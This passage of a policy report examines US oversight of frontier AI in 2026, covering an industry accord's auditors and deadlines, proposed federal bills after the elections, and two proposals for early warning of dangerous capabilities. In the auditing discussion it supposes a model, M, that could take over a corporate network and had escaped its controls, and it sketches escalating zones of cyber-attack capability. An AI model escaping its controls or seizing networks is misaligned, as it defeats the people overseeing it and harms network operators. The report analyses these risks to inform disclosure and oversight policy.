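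The auditor reports to the board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so six auditors could test six companies in six ways. Even someone who read every report might be unable to compare them. The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards, which would help. But Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

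The signatories had no published deadlines until December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
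| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. That may be sensible if the auditors help to write the standards, but the committee will probably have little auditing to discuss at its first meetings.

These terms do not require companies to publish audit results, and the public would apparently see only the announcement due in December. The accord does not give the government a right to the auditors' reports either. If an auditor found that M could take over a corporate network and had escaped its controls, the board would know, and the company would decide whom else to tell. Stock market rules could require companies to disclose some of this. In 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission require companies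 to disclose how their boards oversee AI. Investors would then learn about the oversight, but not necessarily what the auditors had found.

According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on October 15, which set a 120-day deadline of February 12, 2027, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. Sean Cairncross was to help run the group that implements the accord, but he left his post the following month.

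### Federal bills after the November elections

Congress could replace these promises with legal requirements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to publish the risks they assessed, the results and their response before releasing a new model. Licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether developers were following their own safety plans, with full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have protected whistleblowers and given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

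Lawmakers then split up the draft. Eleven bills with most of its contents passed the House Science Committee in July. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which was introduced on July 23 and assigned to another committee. The bill's summary lists model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. One federal report would be easier for the public to find and compare, but states could no longer require developers to disclose more.

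Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December, but the elections changed the bargaining. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and by December 1 Trahan was reworking the bill. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

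Bills that don't become law before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. So a law with strong publication duties will probably need Republican support, which makes Obernolte's hesitation important. Democrats need only a majority to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and they have signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

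### Two proposals for earlier warning

All these duties begin only when a model is nearly finished or something has gone wrong. Pistillo and Stix proposed in 2024 that developers report sooner. They start from agreed *red lines*, levels of risk that are unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and work back to the *precursory capabilities* that a model would show before reaching them. Their *zoning taxonomy* groups these precursors by how close they are to the red line.

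For an attack on a corporate network, an early zone might include models that can exploit a known flaw in one program. A later zone might include models that can move from machine to machine with hints from a person, and the red line might be a model that can take over the network unaided. Developers would report each precursor capability when they first found it in their own tests, before releasing the model. The AI safety institutes that received the reports would share them with each other and protect them more strictly as models approached the red line.

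The scheme assumes that capabilities arrive roughly in order. The large jumps in cyber ability in April 2026 suggest that one new model could cross several zones at once, in which case the early and late warnings would come together. Developers would also have to agree on the zones, and a company whose model was about to enter one would have an incentive to move the boundary. Pistillo and Stix deliberately set aside what the wider public should learn. A natural addition would be a public notice that some model had entered a given zone, without identifying the model or the test.

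*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) focuses more on what happens after someone reports a *dual-use* capability, meaning one with both helpful and harmful applications. It proposes a system modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. A *finder*, such as a developer or an outside tester, sends evidence of a worrying capability to a central *coordinator*. The coordinator passes the important reports to *defenders*, the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and respond. If M's network result went through this system, the maker of the login program would hear about the flaw, and infrastructure operators would hear that unaided attacks were now possible. Since no patch can remove M's general skill, defenders would mostly strengthen their own systems and press the developer for better safeguards.

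Governments have since adopted pieces of both schemes, though not necessarily because of these papers. GOLD EAGLE coordinates work on software flaws, which are only the product layer of a finding. The June order gives officials and trusted partners early access to some models, but only if the developer volunteers. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The nearest equivalents now are the European Union's two-week notification and California's summaries of internal risks. British and American testers exchange results, as their joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows, but no common set of zones has emerged.

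The handling of the encryption discoveries came closest to the process O'Brien and colleagues described. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses using unreleased models and reported them to the government, and the NSA told the operators of sensitive networks what to do. That part seems to have worked. The confusion began among everyone else, and neither proposal had made much provision for them.
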